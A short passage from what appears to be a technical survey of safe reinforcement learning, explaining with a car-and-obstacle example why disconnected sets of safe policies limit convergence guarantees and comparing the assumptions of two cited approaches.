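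Even with a correct model and a safe starting policy, an agent may not reach some safe policies. Suppose a car's starting policy passes an obstacle on the left, but passing on the right would be faster. A gradual change from one policy to the other goes through policies that hit the obstacle. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the set of safe policies can be disconnected in this way. They guarantee a nearly optimal policy only among those that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the starting policy. The agent may still discover the route on the right if its model happens to be accurate there, but this is not guaranteed.

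Wendl and colleagues prove convergence to the best safe policy without this restriction. This seems possible because they assume that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy, so the prior policy can rescue the car anywhere on the best route. The designer has to guarantee this before the car has driven that route.
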